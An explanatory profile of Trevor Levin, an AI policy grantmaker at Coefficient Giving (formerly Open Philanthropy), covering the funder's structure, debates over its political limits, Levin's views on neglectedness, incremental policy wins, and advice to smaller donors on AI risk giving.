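# Trevor Levin on funding AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy

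## Trevor Levin's job and the funder he works for

Trevor Levin is a Program Officer at Coefficient Giving, one of the largest philanthropic funders of work on the risks of artificial intelligence. The organisation was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. As a grantmaker in AI governance, Levin finds, assesses and recommends projects for funding. AI governance covers the laws, institutions, standards and company rules that shape how people build and use AI. Berger and Oehlsen explain in their account of the funder's strategy, *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, that money in this field goes to work such as think tanks, academic centres, research on policy proposals, and fellowships that help people into government offices.

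Levin has a degree in social studies from Harvard and worked as an assistant project manager at CAMBA Housing Ventures, a nonprofit developer, according to an older staff biography from Open Philanthropy. He was then a student in Harvard's joint programme in law and public policy, and spent a summer as a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. He co-founded the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which runs courses and research programmes for students interested in AI risk, before joining Open Philanthropy in June 2023.

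Levin joined a tiny team. In *AMA* that October, Cotra, Hazell and colleagues (2023) took public questions about a new hiring round. Luke Muehlhauser, who had led the AI governance grantmaking since about 2019, answered some of them. He wrote that for several years the strategy had been so unclear that he was afraid to hire people into jobs that might disappear. He now thought this was a mistake and wished he had started hiring by 2021. About two unadvertised hiring rounds had since brought in Alex Lawsen, Levin and Julian Hazell, but the larger team still didn't have time to pursue every opportunity and was turning some down.

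Levin started as a Program Associate, according to an old forum profile under the name levin. A later profile lists him as an Associate Program Officer. His current staff biography, Coefficient Giving's *Trevor Levin*, lists him as a Program Officer who focuses on US AI policy grants and programme strategy. Coefficient Giving's 2026 job notice, *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, describes Program Officers as people who "own a significant fraction of their team's strategy", design new grant programmes or manage several people.

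### How a grant comes about

A grant can begin with an application, or with a grantmaker who thinks an organisation should exist and looks for someone to found it. The grantmaker then investigates, which Coefficient Giving describes as a short, practical research project on one question: "Should this project be funded, and at what level?" If the answer is yes, Coefficient Giving recommends the grant to a donor, who decides whether to fund it.

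For most of the organisation's history that donor has been Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. The phrase "Open Philanthropy funded X" therefore leaves out the donor's decision to accept Open Philanthropy's recommendation. This did little harm while Good Ventures accepted nearly all of them, but by late 2024 the two had diverged enough that a critic on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, proposed dropping the phrase. Muehlhauser agreed and said his team was already trying to do so.

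The sums have grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts the total for 2025 at over $1 billion, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that by September 2026 the organisation was on track to give away $2 billion that year and had given about $7 billion since it began. Much of this money goes to causes unrelated to AI. The newest commitment, announced by Reid (2026) on 30 November in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, goes to global health.

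The better figure for Levin's area comes from a spring 2026 hiring notice, in which Coefficient Giving said it planned to allocate around $1 billion that year across AI safety and catastrophic biological risks. A year earlier, Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil's GCR team is growing* had forecast well over $500 million for AI and biosecurity. Neither figure separates out US AI policy, but Coefficient Giving said in the hiring notice that it expected each new AI policy grantmaker to allocate tens of millions of dollars a year, sometimes substantially more.

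### The "status quo" exchange of October 2023

Four months into the job, in the question session of October 2023, Levin met suspicion about what Open Philanthropy discouraged as well as what it funded. Someone asked when people who care about global catastrophic risks should decide *not* to work there. A critic with experience in AI policy replied that the organisation was cautious and biased towards inaction, and that it wanted good relations with the leading AI companies. The critic also wrote that it had "taken a bet on the scaling labs" (the companies building ever larger models) and sometimes used its influence to press organisations not to disrupt the status quo. The harshest criticism, raised only as a possibility, was that Open Philanthropy had done more harm than good by steering money and talent towards the companies.

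The critic also argued that one more applicant would make little difference because many able people wanted to work there, and that a junior recruit who hoped to change the organisation's direction from inside would probably fail.

Levin replied from his forum account, tlevin. He said that he had joined in June, that he was writing in a personal capacity, and that colleagues might disagree. On the main charge, he wrote, "I really don't think OP is in the business of preserving the status quo." He said staff who worked on AI held a range of opinions on almost everything, but he thought none of them felt good about the current situation. He added that people, including some with no grant, often asked staff what they thought of a plan, and staff would tell them if it looked counterproductive. His example of an action both disruptive and useful was the statement on extinction risk that the Center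 for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published in May 2023. He wrote that people at Open Philanthropy were excited about it and spent a good deal of time finding signatories before it came out.

He conceded that Open Philanthropy recruited more easily than many other organisations, though perhaps less easily than the AI companies. But he thought the jobs called for a rare mix of traits and that, "at risk of self-flattery", the people in them would be hard to replace. He said senior staff had strong opinions but engaged with junior staff and sometimes changed their minds, and the strategy was moving so fast that a new hire could shape whole areas of it. Another recent recruit similarly said the hard part of the job had been how much he had to decide for himself.

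The two sides disagree less about the facts than their tone suggests. Levin denied that the aim was to keep things as they were, but not that staff tell people when they dislike a plan. Advice from the field's biggest funder can still work as pressure, whatever the adviser intends, because the person receiving it may need a grant next year. In 2024 another critic, on the forum LessWrong, cited the same statement Levin had used as an example. The critic said it would probably never have happened if its organiser had been closely tied to Open Philanthropy's circle, where people expected one another to check in before acting. Both accounts can be true, since helping to collect signatures for someone else's statement is different from being a place where such statements start. The second critic also acknowledged that the blocking of other people's projects had become less severe over time.

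Levin did not respond to the point about AI companies. Muehlhauser later did, posting a list of times Open Philanthropy staff and grantees had publicly criticised the companies. He then had to withdraw two names, both journalists whose publication had never received the funder's money. More grounds for the suspicion have emerged since. Moskovitz held a stake in Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, and moved it to his charity in 2025, when it was reportedly worth about $500 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, told Smith in 2026, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

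The critics and Levin's team were both moving toward more advocacy and public communication. In December 2023, in a discussion of the European Union's AI Act, Levin, posting as tlevin, described Open Philanthropy's strategy as "pretty bullish" on both. He wrote that the time it took to hire staff who knew those fields had held this work back.

### The limit on right-of-centre policy work

Staff time and the donor's wishes were both constraints. The donor's wishes became a public issue in June 2024, when Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of sub-causes, which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and by default would not enter new ones. Open Philanthropy said it would set a higher bar for grants that might draw on Good Ventures' limited attention. It also called its heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk.

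Later that year, a critic on LessWrong made the sharper claim that, as far as the critic could tell, Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center" because of Moskovitz's attachment to the Democratic Party. The critic worried that policy groups dependent on this money would avoid working with Republicans for fear of losing their funding, and that if enough groups did this, AI safety would become one party's cause.

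Muehlhauser confirmed part of this on the EA Forum around the end of 2024, as Republicans were about to take control of the White House and Congress. Good Ventures had indicated "some time ago" that it did not think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He wrote that the boundary was fuzzy and might shift, but that it was far from ruling out anything "even slightly" right of centre. Good Ventures already funded groups that dealt regularly with Republicans, such as the Horizon fellowship, which places people with technical knowledge in policy jobs. Open Philanthropy recommended that other donors fund the work Good Ventures would not.

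His main argument was that good funding opportunities were scarcer than money. Millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for right-of-centre groups working on catastrophic AI risk, but his team had searched for years and found only a few that met its standards. He said anyone who wanted to start such a group should do so and apply for funding.

The critic replied that Muehlhauser's team had little contact with the people who could do the work because of earlier choices by the funder and its donor. The critic has a point. If founders on the right believe they can't get the money, few will send proposals, and the funder will see a shortage of good projects. So even if Muehlhauser described the shortage accurately, the donor's limits may still have done damage. The shortage does count against the stronger claim that there was no money.

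It is unclear how far other donors could fill the gap. The critic estimated that Good Ventures supplied at least 95% of all the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, particularly for his own team. The growth figures in the CEO's letter imply that other donors supplied very roughly 15% of the total in 2024 and about a fifth in 2025. These raw figures support Muehlhauser, but the critic wanted to exclude grants that those donors would have made anyway, and no published figure does that.

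tlevin later sent readers of one of his own comments to this thread, as the place to learn about the funder's "ability to support right-of-center policy work", without adding an argument of his own.

The limit loosened on 1 October 2025, when Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures was open to a wider range of recommendations in right-of-centre AI policy, considered case by case for now. Open Philanthropy played down the news because it could by then take more of these grants to other donors. Its official position was already bipartisan. Berger and Oehlsen call it a mistake to pull safety into "straightforward partisan frames" because lasting US policy usually needs votes from both parties.

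### The 2026 reorganisation

Caleb Watney now oversees US AI policy at Coefficient Giving, along with its fund for economic growth and abundance and its relations with government. The organisation announced his appointment on 9 July 2026 in *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*. Watney had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a nonpartisan Washington think tank and an early grantee. Muehlhauser had helped to recruit him to hand over the US portfolio, and renamed his own team "AI Governance & International Policy". That team may still make some US grants, but the stated hope is that Watney will eventually take over all of the US work.

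In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney argues that when one faction becomes too closely identified with an idea, the other side defines itself against it, and the next administration guts whatever the last one built. He wants coalitions that cross party lines, and think tanks "in every nook and cul-de-sac of the political spectrum". His concern is close to what the critic of 2024 feared, but he treats it as a reason to fund more widely. He also expects people rather than money to be the binding constraint, as Muehlhauser had said of the right-of-centre groups.

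It is not entirely clear which team Levin is now on. Coefficient Giving lists him under "AI Governance & Policy", the name that Muehlhauser's team gave up in July, but describes his job as US AI policy. At least one colleague has changed teams. Zachary Atran, an adviser on US AI policy who arrived in March 2026, was first listed under the old team name, but his newer entry, Coefficient Giving's *Zachary Atran*, puts him under "U.S. AI Policy". Levin's duties suggest that he has moved too, but they don't confirm it.

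Levin has also not published a programme of his own for either team. His views appear in forum posts, short notes and replies to other people, and he states on his profile, tlevin, that he posts "in a personal capacity unless stated otherwise". That notice matters because the organisation's staff disagree about a good deal. In the 2023 question session, one participant wrote that there was no house view even on how soon powerful AI would arrive or how likely it was to end in disaster. Levin's posts are good evidence of how one grantmaker there reasons, but they do not set out Coefficient Giving's priorities, and a grant applicant who read them that way could easily be misled.

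## How Levin judges which AI policy work deserves money

Levin made his most general argument about what to fund on 5 March 2025 in *tlevin's Quick takes* (2023), his page of short notes on the EA Forum. He wrote that he sometimes tells people, exaggerating on purpose, that the concept of neglectedness "has been a disaster for EA" (effective altruism). A problem is neglected when few resources already go to it, and effective altruists often treat that as a reason to work on it. Levin kept hearing "but that's not neglected" as a reason to drop a plan, and he thought examining the plan itself more closely would usually be a better guide.

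### The argument against neglectedness

The idea comes from a framework that Holden Karnofsky developed around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy. The careers charity 80,000 Hours later presented a quantitative version, which Owen Cotton-Barratt had worked out in 2014. It scores a problem on three ratios:

- importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional rise in resources
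- neglectedness = proportional rise in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness cancels most of the terms. The share of the problem solved is the denominator of importance and the numerator of tractability, while the rise in resources is the denominator of tractability and the numerator of neglectedness. This leaves good done ÷ extra dollar, which is what a funder wants to know.

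Levin would estimate that number directly. He thinks the framework replaces one hard question with two hard ones. A grantmaker has to guess what share of a problem each 1% rise in resources would solve, as if that share didn't depend on how much had already been spent. The grantmaker then has to add up the resources already going to the problem, though much of the money may be going to things that don't work. *Against neglectedness*, an earlier forum post, makes a similar point about the algebra. The middle terms cancel, so any other quantity could take their place without changing the answer.

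Despite the cancelling, anyone estimating the value of the next dollar still needs some idea of how many have already been spent. Suppose that solving a problem completely is worth 100 units of good, and that the first dollar solves 1% of it and the tenth only 0.1%. The first dollar then does one unit of good and the tenth does a tenth of a unit. Levin accepts this. He calls neglectedness a heuristic for tractability, because where a lot of money has already gone, someone has probably tried the best ideas. But he thinks it is weak evidence, and that a grantmaker who can look at actual projects has better evidence.

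Levin gave examples of good opportunities in very crowded fields. The world spends more than $2 trillion on scientific research, yet Open Philanthropy's science programme supported computational protein design work that later won a Nobel Prize. In US politics, which people also often call crowded, effective altruists have started or funded groups in polling and message-testing (trying out political messages on voters) that Levin said had outcompeted established organisations.

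Michael Dickens, who writes about charitable giving on the forum, was unconvinced. He couldn't think of a good intervention that wasn't neglected, and he thought "scientific research" was far too broad a category. He compared this to saying that shrimp welfare isn't neglected because animal shelters get a lot of money. Levin accepted the point about science but said it applied equally to US politics, which people dismiss as a whole. Another commenter, using an example closer to Levin's job, said that information security in the US government gets a fair amount of attention, while standards for the data centres that train the most advanced models get little. Dickens and Levin could both fund the same project on those standards, even though Dickens would call them neglected and Levin would call them a good opportunity in a crowded field.

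Karthik Tadepalli and Benjamin Tereick raised stronger objections. Tadepalli pointed out that every neglected field is part of some crowded one, so good grants inside crowded fields are not evidence either way. The greater danger was funging, where a gift only leads another funder to give less. If many think tanks had planned to run polls on AI safety and plenty of funders had wanted to pay for them, the polls would still have been important and feasible, but effective altruist money would have changed nothing because they would have happened without it.

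Tereick suggested asking whether solving a problem would be good, whether you can solve it, and how many other people are trying. Levin first asked why the number of other people matters if you can solve the problem. He then edited his reply to say that the "will someone else" point "seems quite relevant".

That short edit restores much of the role of neglectedness. Levin had proposed judging projects by importance times tractability alone, but a project can score well on both just as another funder is about to pay for it. The edit leaves intact his complaint about people who use neglectedness to rule out whole fields. He also uses evidence of neglectedness himself. In an earlier comment exchange, posting as tlevin, he told Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours that a comparison between causes should count the resources spent over past decades as well as this year's. He gave the example of avoiding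 nuclear war, which had been a top priority for decades and had left behind a lot of intellectual and policy infrastructure. Todd agreed, and took this as a reason to favour AI safety, which was getting less neglected each year but was still a very new field.

### What is better US policy worth?

Direct estimates also have problems, as Levin found when other people made some. For *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker, asked readers to compare things a funder might buy. The readers had experience in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Alexander received 61 responses and kept 50, dropping the others mostly because the respondents had failed a comprehension question.

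Respondents valued each item in a single unit, the value of a training programme such as MATS producing one more technical alignment researcher of typical quality. Their median answer for giving $1 million to a smart grantmaker who shared their values implied that a researcher was worth $125,000. At the median, a good video explainer was worth two researchers and a technical AI academic was worth five. An improvement of five percentage points in US AI policy was worth 65 researchers, or about as much as $8.1 million for a good grantmaker, 32.5 good video explainers or 13 technical AI academics.

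Levin, commenting as tlevin, called this "extremely implausibly bearish on public policy". He wrote that the United States can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies and for much of the hardware they need, and that it has a $6 trillion budget and the world's most powerful military. He admitted he was biased, but thought the respondents were "massively overrating the importance of the alignment community relative to the US government".

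Alexander mostly agreed, but then gave the best argument on the other side. The leading AI think tanks were asking for grants of $2 million to $5 million and seemed fairly influential. So a grantmaker with $8 million might be able to improve policy by 5%, in which case the two *should* be worth the same. Levin's argument about the next dollar requires knowing both how much a better policy would be worth and how much it costs to get one, but his list of what the US government can do shows only the first.

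Another commenter complained that "5%" was very badly defined. If it meant the government's competence on extreme AI risks, which the commenter put close to zero, 32 good videos could easily raise it by more than 5%. Alexander had in fact defined it by asking respondents to picture the range of possible US AI policies, ranked from worst to best by their own standards, and move its centre from the 50th percentile to the 55th without changing its spread. The commenter agreed that this was better, but saw little difference between those two percentiles and would probably still have taken the videos. Someone who thinks a slightly better policy could prevent a catastrophe would choose differently. The definition clarified the question, but respondents still had to decide how much such a shift matters, which was most of the dispute.

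Alexander found no interesting difference between respondents with policy experience and those with technical experience, which suggests that technical researchers were not simply favoring their own field. The result is still only modest evidence against Levin, since everyone in the sample read the same blog and had a background in alignment. Some of the other implied trade-offs also look odd. A reader commenting on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* calculated from the medians that it would take 93 typical policy people, or between four and five extraordinary ones, to produce the five-point improvement. If that is anywhere near right, a funder should spend a great deal of time looking for the extraordinary ones.

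Alexander warned that the money figure came from a wide range of answers and that the results were only a very rough starting point. This poses a problem for Levin's advice to estimate value directly. Fifty people with relevant experience disagreed widely when they tried this, and Levin thought their middle answer was badly wrong. A specific grant proposal is easier to value than "US AI policy" in the abstract, but a grantmaker still must decide what a policy win is worth before comparing it with anything else.

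### Small wins or bold demands

In February 2025 Levin described his biggest disagreement with people he had met at an effective altruism conference. They would ask whether a particular policy or technical win mattered at all unless some other, harder thing also happened. Levin thought the harder thing might very well fail and the win would still be useful, and he could imagine the win turning out to matter a great deal.

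He described the difference as "cluster thinking" versus "sequence thinking". Sequence thinking follows a single chain of steps, so one failed step can make all the earlier ones look worthless. Cluster thinking weighs many separate considerations. Levin's approach guards against giving up on useful work just because the full plan looks doubtful. But one can tell a hopeful story about nearly any policy, so a grantmaker still has to judge how likely the story is.

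Levin showed the same preference in a note of 30 April 2024, where he argued that some people in AI safety policy relied too much on the idea of the Overton window, the range of policy ideas taken seriously at a given time. Advocates often hope that a radical demand will widen the window and make moderate demands look reasonable. Levin thought a radical demand could also narrow the window, and that the metaphor makes this risk easy to miss because people trying to open a real window rarely shut it by accident.

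He preferred the image of a ratchet, in which a minor change is hard to reverse once it passes and makes the ideal policy look like a smaller step. He thought the more effective people in Washington look for small wins that are good in themselves and "shrink the size of the ask" for what they ultimately want. A radical proposal can make its supporters and their allies look unreasonable. Policymakers have very little time, and Levin thought they judge proposals quickly by signs of credibility and consensus. His argument here was about the best route to large changes, although critics accused Open Philanthropy of favouring the status quo.

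When he debated the note on LessWrong, his example was the farm lobby, which stays on good terms with everybody and collects tens of billions of dollars in subsidies every year. He also pointed to the reporting requirements in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which would give the government an office to collect information about the most advanced models and the legal authority to do so. Most people would have called the order's contents minor next to a licensing system or a pause in AI development, but a later administration could expand the office and its authority without having to create them. Officials would also get used to handling the information, and it would come to seem natural for the government to have it.

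Levin said he knew of little systematic evidence on either side and asked for some. A commenter with long experience in Washington said that Congress now passes fewer bills than in any other modern period, and that those it does pass tend to be very large, either transformative laws such as Obamacare and the CHIPS Act or must-pass packages such as the reauthorisation of the aviation regulator. The commenter couldn't think of anyone effective in Washington who had adopted a strategy of small wins. This is a good objection to expecting a steady series of small AI bills. But the commenter also said that must-pass packages pick up many small proposals, and a modest request seems well suited to being added to one.

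Another advocate had asked roughly 20 to 40 policymakers from outside AI safety circles what annoyed them about meetings. None complained about ideas being too radical. The closest complaint was about visitors who didn't understand why their idea couldn't happen, for example because a particular committee had to approve it. Many staff members were curious about the more extreme scenarios. The advocate concluded that people lose credibility by being uninformed, rude or vague about what they want.

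This is the most direct evidence in the debate, but it is informal, and people asked about annoying meetings may think of bad manners before bad ideas. Levin replied that the two problems are hard to separate, because more radical proposals need better explanations and usually involve more complicated procedures. Amending an existing export-control law is fairly simple, whereas a new agency to license AI model training is both outside the Overton window and very complicated to set up.

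They also disagreed about which bold moves had worked. The advocate listed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and an article in *TIME* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Levin agreed about the first two, but said that warning of a danger is very different from telling particular governments or companies to do something drastic. He regularly heard people cite "bombing datacenters", which they associate with Yudkowsky's article, as an example of an extreme policy. Sometimes this seemed to make a milder idea sound reasonable, but at other times people used it as proof that those worried about AI want to do crazy things.

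On the EA Forum, Tyler Johnston offered Levin some of the social science he had asked for. People's judgments drift towards the first figure they hear, which is why shops advertise discounts from inflated prices. People also hide opinions they think are unpopular, so one person who speaks up can free others to do the same. Johnston thought lawmakers might be hiding their views on AI in this way. He also cited research on a "radical flank effect", in which activism outside the Overton window raises public support for moderate demands. He said some evidence pointed the other way but judged the supporting evidence stronger. Levin called this "pretty compelling". But it applies more to public campaigns than to his main worry, because a congressional office that finds one group unreasonable can stop taking meetings with its allies.

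Levin's biggest concession was about timelines. He wrote that if powerful AI is only about three years away, there may be no chance to build on small wins, and a 2% chance of getting the policy you think will actually work is the better choice. With five years, he still favoured small steps, because someone who wanted an ambitious policy by 2029 would be better placed after getting a little of it in 2024 and a little more in 2026.

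### How the argument has held up

Levin had used the executive order to illustrate the ratchet, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office. The administration kept the government's AI Safety Institute under a new name, and some of the officials' experience presumably survived too. But small measures are only hard to reverse if something protects them, such as a statute or support from both parties.

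Levin, posting as tlevin, published an account of the political agreement on the European Union's AI Act on 15 December 2023. His view of the Act had changed that year, as he explained in his comments. In the spring he was pleased to find that it dealt more with future, more dangerous systems than he had expected, and he hoped it would pass. By the autumn he thought much of its value would depend on implementation, because the same wording could lead to very different requirements. The text left many important details to standard-setting organisations and bodies in the member states.

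This means that the work worth funding can start once a law passes. It also makes the Act hard to cite as evidence for either side of the Overton debate. Levin thought that the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in AI development, and several less radical groups had probably all been important to the Act.

California's experience is similarly mixed. On 29 September 2025, tlevin published *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A year earlier, the governor had vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill by the same state senator. Supporters of small wins can point out that the modest bill became law, while supporters of bold demands can answer that the bigger fight came first and may have made SB 53 look like a reasonable compromise.

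Alexander raised a different drawback of bills like SB 1047. He suspected that a good outcome might depend mostly on how much effort AI companies put into alignment at the critical moment. If five such bills led the companies' executives to see safety as a cause championed by a political opponent they hated, he wasn't sure that safety advocates would be winning. He leaned towards activism that achieves a lot relative to the goodwill it uses up, while preparing for a pause campaign later, when the danger would be more obvious.

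A ratchet can also hold a bad policy in place. Maxwell Tabarrok, arguing on the forum against advocating AI regulation, gave the example of the US law that requires environmental reviews. Environmentalists got the legal powers they asked for, and other people then used those powers for different ends. Levin, posting as tlevin, replied that some regulations backfire but others work, such as the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol, and that Tabarrok would have to show why AI rules would resemble the failures. Levin is right that a few examples don't settle the matter, but that applies to his own examples too. His employer, Open Philanthropy, admitted in an older account of its grants, *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, that it was unsure whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risks or increase them, for instance by giving an advantage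 to countries with lower safety standards.

Levin's own preferred policy is bold. In 2025 he sketched a bargain between effective altruists and the investor Peter Thiel. Governments would leave alone AI whose effects were on the scale of the 1990s internet, aggressively regulate AI that could cause a catastrophe, and require tests before release to tell the two apart. One critic doubted that this distinction would hold, because AI abilities are so general that a system capable of producing modest economic growth might also be capable of great harm. Levin accepted that a model might trigger a biological-weapons rule before it could add 10% to the economy, but thought the critic was comparing scores on biology tests with real economic effects.

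Strict rules of this kind are popular with voters. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June. Majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and 86% of respondents wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. These results make it harder to argue that strong demands sound unreasonable to the public, although voters give up nothing by telling a pollster that they want an off switch. The poll is weaker evidence of how such demands sound to policymakers, who have to deal with the companies, the committees and the details.

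Anyone who still expects powerful AI by 2029 now has about three years left, so by Levin's own reasoning it might be better to try for the ideal policy, even if it is unlikely to succeed.

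## What smaller donors can fund that large foundations cannot

Levin has also written for people who give thousands of dollars rather than millions. In *A case for donating to AI risk reduction*, posted under the username tlevin on 2 December 2024, he argued that these donors could make a difference in several kinds of work. Many of them had assumed that big foundations would fund any good project on AI risk with or without their help. Levin mentioned that several senior colleagues at Open Philanthropy had argued with him about his claim, but he didn't give their arguments.

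He was answering a worry about funging. Suppose a think tank needs $1 million and a large foundation is ready to cover whatever other donors don't. If you give the think tank $10,000, the foundation gives $990,000 instead of $1 million, and the think tank ends up with the same budget. Your $10,000 isn't wasted, but in effect you have given it to the foundation to spend on whatever comes next on its list.

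### Four gaps in the large funders' coverage

Levin thought this would not happen with work that benefits from independence. Some groups are more effective, or more secure, if the main funders pay for only a small part of what they do, and a large foundation can't meet that need by giving more. In a list of staff suggestions that Open Philanthropy (2024) published the same day, his colleague Nick Gabrieli wrote that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs the Horizon fellowship, was among the grantees that would gain most from more varied funders. Muehlhauser soon added that local funders were a better fit for some policy groups outside the United States, and that some organisations preferred money from funders with no connections to AI companies.

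Other work needs money sooner than large funders can provide it, or is too small for them to notice. Levin's examples were time-sensitive events, individual projects and people changing careers. A grantmaker who must allocate tens of millions of dollars a year has little reason to spend a day on a $5,000 request, even a good one.

US law creates another gap for smaller donors to fill by capping what one person may give to a candidate's campaign or to an ordinary political action committee (PAC), which collects money from many people and passes it to candidates. The cap is the same for a billionaire as for anyone else, so a campaign that wants more money needs more donors.

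Finally, the major funders have decided to stay out of some areas. When a reader asked which, Levin named some forms of policy advocacy and research on moral patienthood, the question of which beings matter morally for their own sake. Good Ventures' limit on right-of-centre policy work left a similar gap. Replying to Levin's post, Holly Elmore recommended PauseAI US, which organises protests for a pause in AI development, and said individual donors could help it a great deal.

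A gift in one of these areas can't displace a Good Ventures grant, because Good Ventures wouldn't have made one. It can still displace another donor's gift, since Open Philanthropy was telling more than 20 other donors about projects that Good Ventures wouldn't fund. And if the large funders stayed out because the work was poor, it isn't worth funding.

### Giving directly or through a fund

Donors can look for such work themselves or give to a fund whose managers choose the projects. Levin mentioned four funds, including the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund.

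Levin thought direct giving was faster and let donors support campaigns and lobbying groups, which some funds may be unable to do. A few recipients also might not want money from certain funds, for the sake of their reputations. Donors who assess projects themselves don't have to defer to anyone, and they add to the field's limited capacity for judging proposals. But funds take donors little time, often bring a tax deduction, and let people give the same amount every year without waiting for a good opportunity. Levin's colleague Catherine Brewer added in the Open Philanthropy list that pooled money allows larger grants, which let organisations plan several years ahead and are easier to process than many small ones.

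Funds are therefore a sensible choice for someone with little time, but they are least useful for political work, where Levin said he would probably have given if he had been donating that year.

### What he recommended and what he kept private

Levin suggested Epoch, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, for donors who wanted to make a fast, fairly safe and tax-deductible gift. He thought its work had greatly improved the evidence on where AI is heading. Epoch's founder, Jaime Sevilla, had said that small donations would pay for more short reports and data analyses. He added that a brief email explaining the gift would also help, because the staff were "starved for feedback".

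In the comments, Levin added Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI, and endorsed all of his teammates' suggestions on AI. Those were Horizon, the pooled funds, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (a British think tank), and Americans for Responsible Innovation (an advocacy group led by a former congressman). Open Philanthropy was matching gifts to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience dollar for dollar at the time, so a donation there would bring in Open Philanthropy money rather than replace it, as long as Open Philanthropy would not have given the matching money anyway.

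Not everyone would have made these choices. Michael Dickens, who had reviewed 28 organisations for his own donations a few weeks earlier, listed both Horizon and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience among the groups he would not fund. He wanted open advocacy for slowing AI down and saw little of it in their published work.

Levin offered to discuss his opinions on policy advocacy and campaigns only in private, and only with people planning to give about $25,000 or more over the next couple of years. He also said he had no specific project in advocacy or moral patienthood that he could pitch convincingly in public.

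A grantmaker has good reasons to be discreet about politics, but Levin's discretion makes the post less useful as practical advice. He didn't name most of the work he thought large funders couldn't support, so a reader with $2,000 to give had to find it alone. Epoch, which he did name, already had support from Open Philanthropy, so a gift to it is fairly exposed to the funging problem.

### Should people who work on AI risk donate to it?

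Levin thought people who work on AI risk had particular reason to give within their own field. They hear about projects that funders may miss or hear about too late, and they can judge those projects better than most donors.

Levin knew that many of them prefer to give elsewhere. Some are unsure that AI is the most important problem and want to hedge. Others give to global health or animal welfare to keep up their morale or to show other people that their altruism is sincere. He suggested working out how large a gift would meet those aims and giving the rest to AI work. He wrote that people who already believe that AI risk is the most pressing cause and that good projects need money may give up a lot of good by sending their whole donation elsewhere.

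He also argued that a person can be unsure which cause matters most and still concentrate on one. Open Philanthropy spreads its money over several causes partly because it doesn't know which view of the world is right. Levin thought this made sense for a budget of that size, or for a whole movement, but much less for one person. Someone who worked several part-time jobs in different causes would never build up much expertise, he said, while a society that put all its resources into a single problem would be making a terrible mistake. Somewhere between these extremes, diminishing returns start to outweigh the benefits of specialising, and he thought individuals were well short of that point.

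The comparison with jobs is a bit misleading, because learning a second profession takes years, while a policy researcher can give to a malaria charity on expert advice in ten minutes. Levin's point about diminishing returns is stronger. A funder with hundreds of millions will have to move on to the second-best opportunity in any field, but a small donor with a few thousand dollars can give it all to the best one they have found.

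Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who worked at Anthropic, agreed in a reply on LessWrong that "major donors won't fund this" was a good reason to look at a project, though he warned that terrible projects go unfunded too. He was more nervous about what happens to a community when people fund others in the field whom they know socially. Levin agreed that donors should apply a strong penalty to gifts that create or worsen this problem. He thought some opportunities avoided it, such as promising policy research by people who lived thousands of miles away and weren't the donor's friends.

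That answer weakens his argument. People in the field hear about unfunded projects early because they know the people involved. If they rule out their friends' projects, they keep their expertise but lose much of the advantage their networks gave them.

### The tax argument

Levin wrote about donations again on 2 December 2025, in a note on US tax. Donors can deduct gifts to charities registered under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code from their taxable income, but not gifts to campaigns or to 501(c)(4) organisations, which may lobby without the same limits. People often get this wrong. In 2026 Transformer, a newsletter about AI policy, corrected an article that had suggested political gifts helped donors avoid taxes.

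Donors in high tax brackets tend to conclude that they should stick to charities. tlevin thought this was a mistake for some of them, and used the example of a single person in San Francisco who earns $500,000 and pays a marginal tax rate of 42.53%. Suppose this person is willing to be $10,000 poorer after tax. The amount the charity can receive is:

$10,000 ÷ (1 − 0.4253) ≈ $17,400

The donor gives $17,400 to a charity and the deduction cuts their tax bill by $7,400, so the gift costs them $10,000. If their employer matches the gift, the charity gets $34,800. A lobbying group would get only $10,000 at the same cost to the donor, even if the employer matches gifts to charities.

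So everyone in a high bracket gets more for their money from a charity. Levin argued that donors should compare themselves with *other donors*, many of whom have the same tax advantage or a better one. An example, which is not his, shows why. Two people want to support one charity and one lobbying group. Each gives up $10,000 after tax, at the rate above, and only one has an employer match.

| Who funds what | Charity receives | Lobbying group receives | Total |
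|---|---|---|---|
| Matched donor funds the charity, unmatched donor the lobbying group | $34,800 | $10,000 | $44,800 |
| Unmatched donor funds the charity, matched donor the lobbying group | $17,400 | $10,000 | $27,400 |

The lobbying group gets the same amount either way, but the charity gets twice as much if the unmatched donor pays for the lobbying.

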